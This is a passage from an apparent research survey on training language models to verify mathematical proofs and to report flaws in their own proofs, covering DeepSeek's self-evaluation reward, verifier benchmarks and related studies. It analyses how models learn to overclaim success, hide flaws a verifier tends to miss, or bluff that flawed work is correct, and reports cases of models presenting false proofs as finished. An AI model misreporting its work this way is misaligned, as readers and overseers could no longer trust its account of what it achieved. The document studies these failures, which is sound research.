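Such an error occurred in NVIDIA's system for the 2026 IMO. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined 25 proofs that their verifiers had accepted on practice problems. One relied on an invalid claim of symmetry, much like GPT-5's false "without loss of generality" on Problem 6, and an explicit counterexample refutes its answer. Yet all 24 judgments, from three versions of the same model, gave it full marks. Under DeepSeek's labelling rule, this proof would have received a 1 without any meta-check, because there was no complaint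 to examine.

Using a different model as the judge won't necessarily correct a verifier's errors. During the contest, NVIDIA's verifiers scored the system at about 32 points out of 42. A panel of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic graded the proofs afterwards and gave about the same total, but the official graders awarded 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, which earned only one official point each. Moshkov and colleagues think the error reflects "a shared blind spot in model-based verification".

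Yang and colleagues audited their automatic labels, which gives a better idea of how often such labels are wrong. They kept a proof only if five judgments from three models all agreed. They then divided the proofs into 30 groups by the source of the problem, the method of writing the proof and the model that wrote it, and had people check samples from each group. To pass, a group's labels had to match the human verdicts at least 75% of the time in the first round, 80% in the second and 90% in the third. Only 18 groups passed, even though the five judgments were unanimous for every proof. Agreement in the accepted groups averaged 94.3%. If that rate held across their 20,904 training examples, about 1,200 labels would still be wrong.

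The audits took less than 100 hours of human work, while labelling everything by hand would have taken an estimated 1,200 hours or more. That seems like little work to find out which labels to throw away, and a similar audit would have made DeepSeek's claim much easier to assess.

### Learning from reference solutions and Lean

Two newer methods try to show the verifier what it missed without asking experts to annotate every proof. The first uses the fact that a model can often find a mistake once it has a correct solution for comparison. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, use two copies of the same model. The teacher sees the reference solution, and the student does not. The student writes a verdict and feedback on a flawed solution, and the training moves its probabilities for each word towards the teacher's. A second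 term rewards correct verdicts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{STV}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}.$$

The first term measures the difference between student and teacher on text the student has written, and λ sets the weight of the verdict term. Training the student on the teacher's finished reports brought no gain. Wu and Raghunathan attribute this to the student drifting into situations the teacher's reports never covered. After training, the verifier works without reference solutions.

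They tested the method with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in loops of up to 20 rounds on hard mathematics problems. On problems that the model sometimes solved, but less than 20% of the time, the loop succeeded 27.4% of the time with the trained verifier, compared with 20.6% with an untrained one. Training on verdicts alone helped only slightly, and a meta-verification reward had little effect.

That last result is not a fair test of DeepSeek's method, because Wu and Raghunathan did not have its meta-verifier and used GPT-5.2 instead. The problems also had final answers that a program could check, so a bad argument that reached the right answer counted as correct. For proofs, the teacher would need a reference proof, and it might mark a valid alternative approach as an error.

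The experiment is still informative about false claims of success. With the untrained verifier, scores rose from round to round while accuracy stagnated. When both verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, those accepted by the trained one were three to five times as likely to be correct.

The second method gets its labels from Lean. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) has a model write each step of a proof twice, once in prose and once in Lean, without feedback from Lean, which then checks the formal steps. The prose steps before the first failure are labelled "correct", and the failing step and everything after it are labelled "incorrect". A second model separates mathematical errors from errors of formal syntax, and checks that the prose of a successful proof matches its formal version. This produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps, without human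 annotators.

Their reward penalises both invented and missed errors. Let R_c be the share of correct steps that the verifier labels correct, and R_i the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. On a flawed proof, the reward is

$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{the overall verdict is right}].$$

If a six-step proof has its first error in step 5, a verifier that accepts every step gets a reward of 0, because R_i is 0 and the verdict is wrong. A verifier that wrongly reports an error in step 2 and rejects every step from there on has R_c = 1/4 and R_i = 1, for a reward of 0.475. A verifier that correctly locates the first error in step 5 gets a reward of 1.

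After training on the LeanPRM data, a 4-billion-parameter model labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of test proofs, up from 48.2%. The same training on PRM800K, an older set of about 800,000 human labels for steps in short mathematics solutions, raised the figure to 60.3%. The test proofs were labelled by the same method as the LeanPRM training data, so results on olympiad proofs from an outside benchmark are stronger evidence. On that benchmark, the average of the model's accuracy on fully correct proofs and its accuracy on all other proofs rose from 53.8% to 66.4%, compared with 57.0% after training on PRM800K. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85.4% with only a prompt.

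Lean's verdicts are reliable, but transferring them to prose introduces errors. Before the final filtering, a blind audit by Claude Opus 5 disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then removed the types of failure that mostly concerned the formal code. Even in the two largest types they kept, the auditor judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound, mostly steps that had failed in Lean for technical reasons. The labels therefore err mainly by marking sound work as flawed, whereas the main risk in DeepSeek's procedure is the opposite. A verifier trained on these labels may reject too many sound steps, but it is less likely to learn that a flawed proof is correct.

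## Rewarding a model for admitting flaws in its own proof

Most readers of a machine-written proof won't run a separate verifier on it, so they see only the proof and whatever the generator writes about it. Shao and colleagues found that what the generator writes about its proof is unreliable. Their generator tended to rate its own proofs as correct when it evaluated them in the same response, although it could repair a proof after outside criticism.

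It isn't clear how much of a model's leniency toward its own proofs comes from judging them in the same response and how much from being the same model that wrote them. *QED* (2026), a report on a system for proving open problems, says that during development, the model tended to accept its own arguments when one session both wrote and checked a proof. Moving the check to a separate call removed the shared context, but the model still often missed subtle flaws in proofs it had written. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports a more controlled test, in which models checked proofs in a simplified formal language. It found no compelling evidence that models accepted their own incorrect proofs more often than incorrect proofs by others. The two findings may both be right, since a formal language leaves little room for persuasive prose.

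DeepSeek's remedy was to train the generator to assess its own proofs and to pay it for accurate assessments, including unfavourable ones.

### The prompt and the reward

The training prompt asks for a solution followed by a section titled "Self Evaluation", which must end with a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The prompt includes the scoring rules that the verifier will use to grade the response. In the self-evaluation, the generator must explain why each key step, and any other step it doubted, is right or wrong. It may give itself a 1 only if it has looked for problems and found none. If it finds a problem that it can't fix, the prompt says it is "totally ok" to present the problem in the final response. The prompt describes the worst response as a wrong solution that the model lies about or declares correct without careful checking. It adds that DeepSeek will know if the model cheats and will penalise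 it.

Huang and Yang's prompt also let the generator report a partial result, but nothing happened to a model that ignored the offer. DeepSeek backs the instruction with a reward:

$$R = R_{\text{format}}\,(0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z), \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

The terms are as follows:

- R_format checks that the response contains a proof and a self-evaluation in the required form. A response that fails this check earns nothing.
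- R_Y is the verifier's score s for the proof, which is 0, 0.5 or 1.
- R_Z is the reward for the self-evaluation.
- R_score is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the score that the generator gave itself.
- R_meta is a meta-verification rating of the self-evaluation, which depends on whether the flaws it reports are real and justify its score.

As in the verifier's training, R_meta removes the reward for invented flaws. If the verifier and the generator both score a proof 0, the generator gets a reward of 0.24 for naming the real error and nothing if every flaw it reports is made up.

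But meta-verification ignores missed errors, so the only penalty for overclaiming comes from R_score, which compares the generator's score with the verifier's.

### What each self-score earns

The table gives the total reward for a well-formed response if meta-verification works perfectly and every self-evaluation deserves a rating of 1.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator scores itself 0 | Generator scores itself 0.5 | Generator scores itself 1 |
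|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

In each row, the generator earns the most by matching the verifier's score. If the proof has a fatal error that the verifier catches, claiming success earns 0 and admitting failure earns 0.24. For a proof with a small gap, an honest 0.5 earns 0.62 and a claim of perfection earns 0.50. Under final-answer rewards, by contrast, admitting failure earned exactly as much as a wrong guess. To justify either of the lower self-scores in the last row, the generator would normally have to invent a flaw, and meta-verification would then reduce the 0.88 to 0.76.

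Confessing a fatal error earns a reward of 0.24, while repairing it raises the reward to 1.00. Shao and colleagues intended this difference, and they write that a good strategy under their reward is to find and resolve as many issues as possible before finalising the response.

The paper doesn't explain why it uses weights of 0.76 for the proof and 0.24 for the self-evaluation, but there is a good reason to give the proof more weight. A generator can always collect 0.24 by writing a worthless proof and scoring it 0. If it makes a serious attempt that has probability p of passing, and still scores it 0, its expected reward is 0.76p + 0.24(1 − p). This is never less than 0.24, so the generator loses nothing on average by trying. If the weights were swapped, the worthless proof would earn a guaranteed 0.76, while an attempt with a 30% chance of passing would earn about 0.60 on average at best,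 unless the generator could tell afterwards whether it had succeeded. The model could then learn to write bad proofs on purpose and score them 0.

The smaller weight can still have a large effect on hard problems. DeepSeek trains with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the verifier gives every proof in the group a 0, R_Y is the same for all of them, so any differences in reward come from the self-evaluations. Training therefore rewards admitting failure most clearly on problems the generator can't solve.

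### The verifier's score in place of the truth

The weakness of this scheme is that s is the verifier's opinion. Consider the simple case in which the verifier gives only 0 or 1, and let p be the probability that it passes the proof. With perfect meta-verification, claiming correctness has an expected reward of

$$0.76p + 0.24p = p,$$

and admitting failure has an expected reward of

$$0.76p + 0.24(1-p) = 0.24 + 0.52p.$$

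Claiming correctness gives a higher expected reward than admitting flaws whenever p is greater than 1/2. The proof itself contributes 0.76p in both cases, so changing the weights would not move this threshold.

Now suppose the generator assigns zero probability to its proof being correct. Then p is the verifier's false acceptance rate. If the verifier passes more than half of flawed proofs, claiming correctness has the higher expected reward, and training pushes the generator to call the proof correct anyway.

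Published verifiers fall on both sides of this line. Kong and colleagues tested general-purpose models on 888 proofs that experts had marked. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, while Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 37.9%. The next table shows the expected rewards with each model as the verifier for a generator that has detected that its proof is wrong.

| Verifier | Invalid proofs accepted (%) | Reward for claiming correctness | Reward for admitting failure |
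|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 26.7 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Admitting a flaw earns a higher expected reward with the strict verifier, but falsely claiming the proof is correct earns slightly more with the lenient one. Neither verifier is DeepSeek's, whose false acceptance rate Shao and colleagues do not report. The calculation also assumes a single verdict per proof, perfect meta-verification, and the same chance of acceptance for every flawed proof. Kong and colleagues left out proofs that were trivial to judge, so both models would probably accept flawed proofs less often in an ordinary sample.

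The last of these assumptions has another problem. A verifier that misses 27% of flawed proofs might catch missing cases nearly every time but nearly always miss one kind of false symmetry argument. For a proof with that symmetry flaw, p is close to 1, so the generator maximizes its reward by claiming the proof is correct, even though the verifier is strict on average. The reward would then train the generator to report the flaws the verifier usually catches and leave out the rest.

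A generator is usually unsure about its proof, and the same arithmetic applies. With the GPT-5.5 verifier, which accepted 78.9% of valid proofs, claiming correctness earns a higher expected reward once the generator thinks the proof is at least 45% likely to be right. Imperfect meta-verification lowers the threshold further, because it can reduce the reward for a genuine admission but normally gives a claim of correctness full marks. If genuine admissions earn an average rating of 0.8, the threshold for p falls from 0.50 to about 0.44.

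The self-score is also a poor measure of the generator's confidence. A generator should score its proof 1 whether it gives the proof a 51% or a 99% chance of passing. Hedging with 0.5 does not help, because it earns half of the self-evaluation reward whatever the verdict, while the better of 0 and 1 earns at least half on average. A penalty based on the squared difference between the scores would partly fix this. The best self-score would then be 0.5 whenever the chance of passing was between 1/4 and 3/4, so a 1 would indicate a chance of at least 3/4.

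### Whether models learn what the reward pays for

Training does not necessarily produce the behaviour with the highest expected reward. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a similar threshold with small open models. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a Python program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and it earns r if a checker confirms the failure. If it answers "correct", it earns b without any check. On a buggy program, a model that bluffs by answering "correct" always earns b, while one that honestly answers "buggy" earns r only if its counterexample works, which happens with probability p. Honesty should therefore survive training if pr is greater than b.

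Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction in seven conditions, covering logic puzzles, code and school mathematics, and it held up fairly well. No run with pr above b ended in a collapse of honesty. Some runs slightly below the threshold also stayed honest, because the models got better at producing valid evidence during training. None of these tasks involves proofs in prose, and the payoffs differ from DeepSeek's, but the results are still a reason to take the one-half threshold seriously as a prediction of what a generator would learn.

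They also show that answers on one class of problem affect answers on another. As the models learned to call correct programs correct, they at first called more buggy programs correct too. Runs just above the threshold became less honest before they recovered. A generator trained on many problems it can solve might similarly start giving its flawed proofs a self-score of 1, since that is the right score for most of its proofs of those problems.

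Increasing the reward for admissions to make up for a lenient verifier can also lead a model to report flaws that don't exist. When Bottman and Oblomkov raised the reward for honest verdicts to three times the break-even level, both code models began to report bugs that weren't there. After 100 training steps, one model called only 45% of correct programs correct, down from 80%, and the other 52%, down from 74%. The equivalent in a proof system would be a generator that reports flaws in its own valid proofs.

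The experiments also give some evidence that a model can answer wrongly even when its internal activations encode the right answer. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to a model's activations before reinforcement learning, to separate logic statements that follow from the given facts from those that don't. They then applied it to ten models that had collapsed during training into claiming that nearly everything followed. The classifier still ranked the two kinds of statement correctly in 92% to 99% of pairs, so the training had not erased the distinction from the activations.

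### DeepSeek's evidence and who graded it

In some of the results Shao and colleagues report for DeepSeekMath-V2, human experts judged the proofs, and in others the team's own verifier did.

| Test | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 91 problems at the level of a national Chinese school contest | DeepSeek's verifier | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subject areas |
| IMO Shortlist 2024, 31 problems | DeepSeek's verifier | Scores rise with more rounds of refinement |
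| IMO 2025 | Experts | 83.3%, with five of six problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Experts | 73.8%, with four of six solved and partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024 | Experts | 118 of 120 points, with 11 of 12 solved |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Experts | Ahead of Google's Deep Think on the easier half, competitive on the harder half |

The experiment on IMO shortlist problems, which the selection committee considered for the contest, uses self-evaluation most directly. The generator was limited to 128,000 tokens per response, and on hard problems it sometimes identified its proof as invalid but had too few tokens left to repair it. Shao and colleagues therefore gave the generator its previous output, including the self-evaluation, and prompted it to try again. This continued until the generator gave its own proof a perfect score or had made eight attempts. They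 ran 32 such threads for each problem and scored each final proof by a majority vote of 32 verifier analyses.

The average score rose substantially as Shao and colleagues allowed more attempts. They also used the generator's own scores to pick the best proof for each problem, and these proofs scored significantly higher than the average thread. They conclude that the generator can reliably tell strong proofs from flawed ones.

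The selection result supports a weaker conclusion, because a generator can be good at picking its best proof and still often overclaim. Suppose 8 of the 32 proofs for a problem are correct, and the generator gives a perfect score to those 8 and to 12 of the 24 flawed ones. A proof chosen at random from these 20 is correct 40% of the time, compared with 25% for all 32, yet 60% of the generator's claims of success are false. Measuring honesty requires counting the flawed proofs that received a perfect self-score, and Shao and colleagues don't report that number. The count is especially important here because a perfect self-score ends the refinement, so a single false claim prevents further repair.

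The choice of grader is an equally serious limitation. Training had rewarded the generator for predicting a verifier's scores and for writing proofs that the verifier scored highly. If both miss the same error, both will give the proof a perfect score, and the experiment will count their agreement as accurate self-assessment. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro has a related bias, since DeepSeek had trained only its own model to score well with that verifier.

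The expert-graded results avoid this circularity, and they are impressive given that the best human score on the same Putnam competition was 90. For the contests, Shao and colleagues used a much larger search, in which the generator also acted as the verifier and checked each candidate proof 64 times. They chose proofs by the results of those separate checks, not by the self-evaluations that the generator attached. The contest scores are therefore good evidence that the whole system can produce correct proofs, but weak evidence about whether the model is honest when it has failed.

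Shao and colleagues address that question for the contests in only one sentence, writing that for problems the system did not fully solve, the generator "typically identifies the genuine issues in its proofs". The reward is meant to produce this behaviour. If the statement holds for Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO, on which the model got no points according to the expert score, then DeepSeekMath-V2 did better than the three models that presented false proofs of that problem as finished. But the team gives no count or examples, and doesn't define "typically". The system fully solved 20 of the 24 problems in the three contests, so at most four contest problems could support the statement. Experts could have checked every self-evaluation for those four in an afternoon or so, and publishing the self-evaluations would have been more informative about overclaiming than any of the scores.

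Outside scores for DeepSeekMath-V2 also measure the quality of its proofs. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports 57.9% on IMO-ProofBench, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (NVIDIA, 2026) reports a mean of 73.8% on the benchmark's harder half, with a DeepSeek model as the grader. These figures come from different graders and possibly from different amounts of computation, so they can't confirm or refute the experts' scores.

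### Successors without the honesty reward

Later teams have copied much of DeepSeek's method, but not always the part that rewards honesty. NVIDIA's system for the 2026 IMO is the clearest case. For supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples, Moshkov and colleagues collected about 126,000 new and revised proofs written by a newer DeepSeek model. They kept only proofs that came with a self-evaluation. They do not describe checking whether the self-evaluations were accurate, although they also trained the model on examples of meta-verification. They ran reinforcement learning separately from the same starting model, using DeepSeek's reward with a weight of 1 on the proof and 0 on the self-evaluation.

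Moshkov and colleagues give no reason for dropping the honesty reward. One may be that their system never relied on self-evaluations, since a panel of verifiers decided which proofs to accept. The system still won a gold medal, so that level is evidently reachable without the reward. But dropping it removes the incentive to admit failure. It also means that when every proof in a group fails, all of them earn 0 and the group gives GRPO no training signal. They used a sampling method that replaces such groups with more informative ones.

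Qu and colleagues also left self-evaluation out of the reward when they trained QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model. They first trained it to imitate about 7,500 responses by DeepSeekMath-V2, deliberately keeping those with incorrect proofs. They then used reinforcement learning to reward proof quality, graded with a marking scheme for each problem. After the imitation stage, the model often wrote hundreds of thousands of tokens on problems it was failing, repeating itself until it ran out of space, and reinforcement learning reduced this. An experienced evaluator later read a sample of proofs and found no clear sign that the model had learned to exploit its automatic grader, although the grader occasionally scored proofs too highly. This check did not cover how the model describes its own failures.

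In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to a model's admissions of failure when the reward doesn't depend on them. Their main task was to combine four numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, so a program could recognise every failure. They started with a small model that already reported many of its failures and trained it only to find correct expressions. They repeated the training 20 times with different random seeds. The share of problems solved varied only from 34% to 49%, but the share of failures admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

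The average admission rate fell only slightly, from 68% to 63%, and half of the 20 runs ended above the starting level. But training made admissions less predictable. Two models with the same test scores could behave very differently when they failed, and a developer who looked only at the scores would not notice. Across the runs, between 9% and 28% of failures came with an explicit false claim of success, and the remaining undisclosed failures ended without comment.

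Feng and colleagues found one way that reinforcement learning discourages a model from admitting failure. The admissions appear in failed responses, which receive a low reward. Training then makes everything in those responses less likely, including the admission, even though it did not cause the failure. When the team shielded the admission from this effect in three pairs of runs, the disclosure rate rose by an average of 19 percentage points but did not become reliably more consistent across runs. Penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed responses did make the rate more consistent, but the small models solved fewer problems.

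DeepSeek's self-evaluation term should counteract this mechanism, because a failed response earns more if it admits its flaws. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) uses a similar combination outside mathematics. The model answers a prompt and then scores its answer from 0 to 9 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. One term of the reward is for the quality of the answer, and another is for agreement between the model's scores and those of an outside judge. The paper argues that without the second term, the self-scores could drift towards a constant, overconfident value. Here too, though, the model learns to agree with a judge, even where the judge is wrong.

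### Self-checking with labels from an answer key

Training doesn't need a judge when the correct verdict is available from another source. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, used problems with known final answers. A small model solved each problem several times, and a program compared its answers with the key. The model then judged its own solutions and earned a reward when its verdict matched the program's. In this phase it received no reward for solving problems. Each batch contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so the model could not do well by always giving the same verdict.

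Chen and colleagues compared this with ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers. They then measured how accurately each model judged solutions written by another model:

| Model size (parameters) | Before training (%) | Trained to solve (%) | Trained to check its own work (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

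Learning to solve problems barely improved the two smaller models' ability to check solutions, if at all, and the 3-billion-parameter model got worse at it. This fits DeepSeek's observation that a capable generator can be a poor judge of its own work. But in the largest model, learning to solve problems produced most of the gain that came from teaching self-checking directly. The advantage of teaching it directly may therefore shrink as models grow, though Chen and colleagues did not test larger models.

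Training only on self-checking also made the models about as good at solving problems as ordinary training did. Averaged over six benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 38.4% after self-check training and 38.9% after ordinary training, and it used about a quarter as many tokens after self-check training. Alternating between the two kinds of training raised its score to 40.3%, while combining both objectives in every step gave 37.2%. DeepSeek's reward adds together scores for proof-writing and self-evaluation, but its wider procedure also alternates, training the verifier before the generator in each round.

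Checking answers against a key doesn't test the argument, though, so a model trained this way could still overclaim about its proof. Chen and colleagues also discarded every problem that the model got wrong on all attempts, reasoning that these provide little useful training signal. The model therefore never practised recognising failure on problems entirely beyond it, where admitting failure would help a reader most.

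## How often verifiers accept flawed proofs

DeepSeek's honesty reward favours false claims of success once the verifier passes more than half of flawed proofs. VerifierBench, the proof-checking half of Kong and colleagues' benchmark, was published in July 2026 and contains 888 expert-marked proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 passed more than half of the flawed proofs in this set, while GPT-5.5 passed well under half. Claude's leniency also led it to accept more of the valid proofs, 96.4% compared with 78.9% for GPT-5.5. The VerifierBench results also cover nine other model configurations.

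### Verdicts on 888 university-level proofs

The experts had doctoral-level training and distinguished fatal errors from recoverable ones, which a small correction would fix. The verifiers saw the problem and the proof but no reference solution. Each model judged every proof four times, and the scores are averages. The last column shows how the score for rejecting invalid proofs changes when the verifier's reasons also count.

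| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs rejected (%) | Rejection score with reasons graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 51.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9 | 65.0 | 50.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5 | 55.2 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
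| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2 | 38.7 | 30.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

A verifier can reject most flawed proofs through skill or just by being strict, since rejecting every proof catches all the flawed ones. One way to separate the two is to subtract the rate at which it accepts invalid proofs from the rate at which it accepts valid ones. This difference is 52 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 34 for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.2 rejects far more invalid proofs than Claude Opus 4.8, but its difference is only 32 points, so it is stricter without being better at telling valid proofs from invalid ones.

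These rates come from deliberately hard cases. Kong and colleagues had Intern-S2-Preview-35B check each proof several times and kept plausible proofs on which its verdicts varied. The labels are also strict, since a proof counts as correct only if the experts found no errors in it, even recoverable ones. Accepting a sound proof with a slip in notation therefore counts as a false acceptance, and the published rates don't separate those cases from missed fatal errors.

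Verifiers had looked much more reliable on easier proofs. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) collected 5,062 model-written proofs, mostly of high-school contest problems, and had 13 human judges mark them as correct or incorrect. GPT-5 matched the human verdict 90.8% of the time. Two human judges who marked the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, so on contest problems a model was already about as reliable as one trained person. Most of the disagreements between judges arose because one had overlooked an error, so expert labels also contain mistakes.

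### Right verdicts with weak reasons

One proof in VerifierBench shows why verifiers' scores fall when their reasons count. The theorem is that, among all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. The proof shows that any shortest curve must have constant curvature, and so must be a circle, but it never shows that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest whole number, because squaring any larger number gives a bigger one, which leaves 1 as the only candidate.

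The experts marked this as a fatal error in Step 9 and also noted a harmless slip in a sign convention in Step 5. A verifier that reports only the slip reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason, and its report scores 0.5 on the scale that Kong and colleagues also use for training. A report that finds the missing existence proof but overlooks the slip scores 0.75, and one that finds both without adding false complaints scores 1.

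The last column of the table is therefore an average with partial credit, and dividing it by the rejection rate gives the average quality of a verifier's correct rejections. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, this comes to

$$\frac{55.1}{73.3}\approx 0.75 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{35.0}{37.9}\approx 0.92.$$

Up to half of GPT-5.5's correct rejections could have earned only 0.5, the lowest mark for a correct rejection. Claude's share can't be much above 15%. Claude rejects few proofs, but its reasons are usually good, perhaps because it flags only the more obvious errors. GPT-5.5 catches many more flawed proofs, but the feedback it gives a generator about them may be less reliable.

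### The errors that escape

Kong and colleagues sorted the 112 flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted by type of error. Reasoning errors, such as unjustified leaps, circular arguments, false claims and miscalculations, accounted for 74. Another 25 had structural errors, meaning that the argument was incomplete or referred wrongly to an earlier step. Together, these two types made up 88% of GPT-5.5's false acceptances and 84% of the 251 by Intern-S2-Preview-35B. Only 11 of the flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted were based on a misreading of the problem or pursued the wrong goal.

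The team concludes that verifiers struggle to examine an argument as a whole. That is plausible, but the counts alone don't establish it, because reasoning errors may make up most of the misses simply because they are the most common errors in the set. To know which errors are hardest to catch, we would need the share of each type that the verifier missed.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) analyses a contest solution that contains an error of this kind. An early proposition establishes that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. Each passage reads well by itself, so a verifier can find the mistake only by comparing the proposition with the lemma's use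 of it. The paper's method makes this comparison easier by having a model rewrite the proof as separate modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and then check them one at a time.

### Proving and checking

If a model's ability to check proofs improved along with its ability to write them, a loop would become safer as its model got better. Kong and colleagues tested this on 31 doctoral-level problems that appear in both halves of their benchmark. They compared how well each of eleven model configurations proved the 31 theorems with how well it judged 91 proofs of them. They combined each verifier's scores on valid proofs (V) and invalid ones (I) into their harmonic mean,

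$$\text{Balanced F1}=\frac{2VI}{V+I},$$

which is low if either score is low.

Models that were better at proving also tended to score higher at rejecting invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.784), but proving skill was only weakly correlated with Balanced F1 (0.214). GPT-5.5 had the highest proving score, 62.1, but its Balanced F1 was only 58.0 because it accepted just 53.3% of the valid proofs in this sample. GLM-5.2 had the highest Balanced F1, 68.1, despite a proving score of only 36.0.

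The first correlation is more relevant to overclaiming, but it may partly reflect strictness. Skill at proving had a correlation of −0.492 with accepting valid proofs, so better provers also tended to reject more valid proofs. The sample is also small, and two of the eleven configurations are the same model at different reasoning settings. Still, the result is a reason not to choose a verifier by its score as a generator. Claude Opus 4.8 scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro at proving these theorems (50.8 to 48.7) but much lower at rejecting bad proofs (47.2 to 63.0).

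### Research mathematics

Tests on research mathematics are smaller because proofs of new results are harder to check than coursework and few experts can mark them. In *LemmaBench*, Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat (2026) take lemmas from recent preprints, have a model gather the definitions each one depends on, and ask models to prove the lemmas. Their first round used about 240 lemmas from one week in August 2025, and each model judged its own proofs. Mathematicians then reviewed 44 of the proofs that had passed and confirmed 83% of GPT-5's, 80% of DeepSeek-R1's and 67% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

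Between a sixth and a third of the "verified" proofs were therefore wrong. The false acceptance rate, which is the share of flawed proofs that pass, is a different measure. GPT-5 had accepted only 12.3% of its attempts, or about 30, which would make about five of them wrong. If nearly all of its roughly 210 rejections were right, it accepted only 2% or 3% of the flawed proofs. When few of the candidates are valid, even a verifier this strict can be wrong about one in six of the proofs it passes. Peyronnet and colleagues see their results as evidence that a model can judge proofs reliably. That seems fair for ranking models, but a mathematician who wants to build on a particular lemma would find an error rate of one in six hard to accept.

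*TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of 398 research-level challenges in theoretical computer science, reports a better result. Its external verifier accepts a proof only with at least two votes in favour, and all 10 accepted proofs that its authors inspected were correct. This sample is small, though, and a verifier whose acceptances were right only 75% of the time would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of getting all ten right.

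*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) compares four ways of checking the same 21 proofs. AI systems wrote the proofs for the First Proof challenge, a set of questions from mathematicians' own research. Experts had judged 11 valid and 10 invalid. Sun counted a flawed proof as caught only if the method also located an error in it, and averaged the results over three trials.

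| Method | Valid proofs rejected (of 11) | Flawed proofs missed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 judges the whole proof | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Codex 5.4 judges the whole proof | 3.67 | 2 |
| Codex 5.4 judges each sentence in turn | 2 | 1 |
| Sun's step-level method | 3 | 0 |

Sun's method makes the model expand every step into a detailed derivation and list each outside theorem it uses, with a proof or a precise source. If the model can't do this for every step, it doesn't accept the proof. The other three methods accepted one flawed proof, by an AI research agent called Aletheia, in every trial. According to Sun, such proofs present false claims about unfamiliar mathematics in a rigorous-looking format, and demanding a source for each claim exposes them.

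It is encouraging that the method caught every flawed proof, but it caught only one more than reading one sentence at a time did, and it also rejected one more valid proof. Both methods judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly. The proofs and the experts' comments on them were also public. Sun discarded runs whose logs mentioned First Proof material, but Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when told just to look for flaws or nontrivial gaps, and Sun suspects that it may have seen the material in training.

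Barkallah and colleagues tested a verifier on mistakes that mathematicians had made and later corrected, rather than on AI-written proofs. They searched for preprints from 2023 to 2025 with a revision note about an error in a particular lemma, theorem or proposition, and checked candidates by hand until they had 100 papers with 109 known errors. The verifier, GPT-5.4 mini, received each full paper and had to list the locations of any errors. Even after the team pooled the findings of eight runs, the verifier had missed about 40% of the known errors. The modular method found more of them than direct checking did, but both missed roughly that share.

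The same model found around 90% of the errors in Hard2Verify, an earlier benchmark of 200 model-written solutions to 80 contest problems. The papers are far longer, and their authors had missed the errors at least once, which probably explains much of the difference. GPT-5.4 mini is not a frontier model, so the 40% figure is better evidence of how hard the task is than of how well the best available verifier would do. That figure also counts a match in location as a success, so a verifier could get credit for objecting to the right lemma for the wrong reason.

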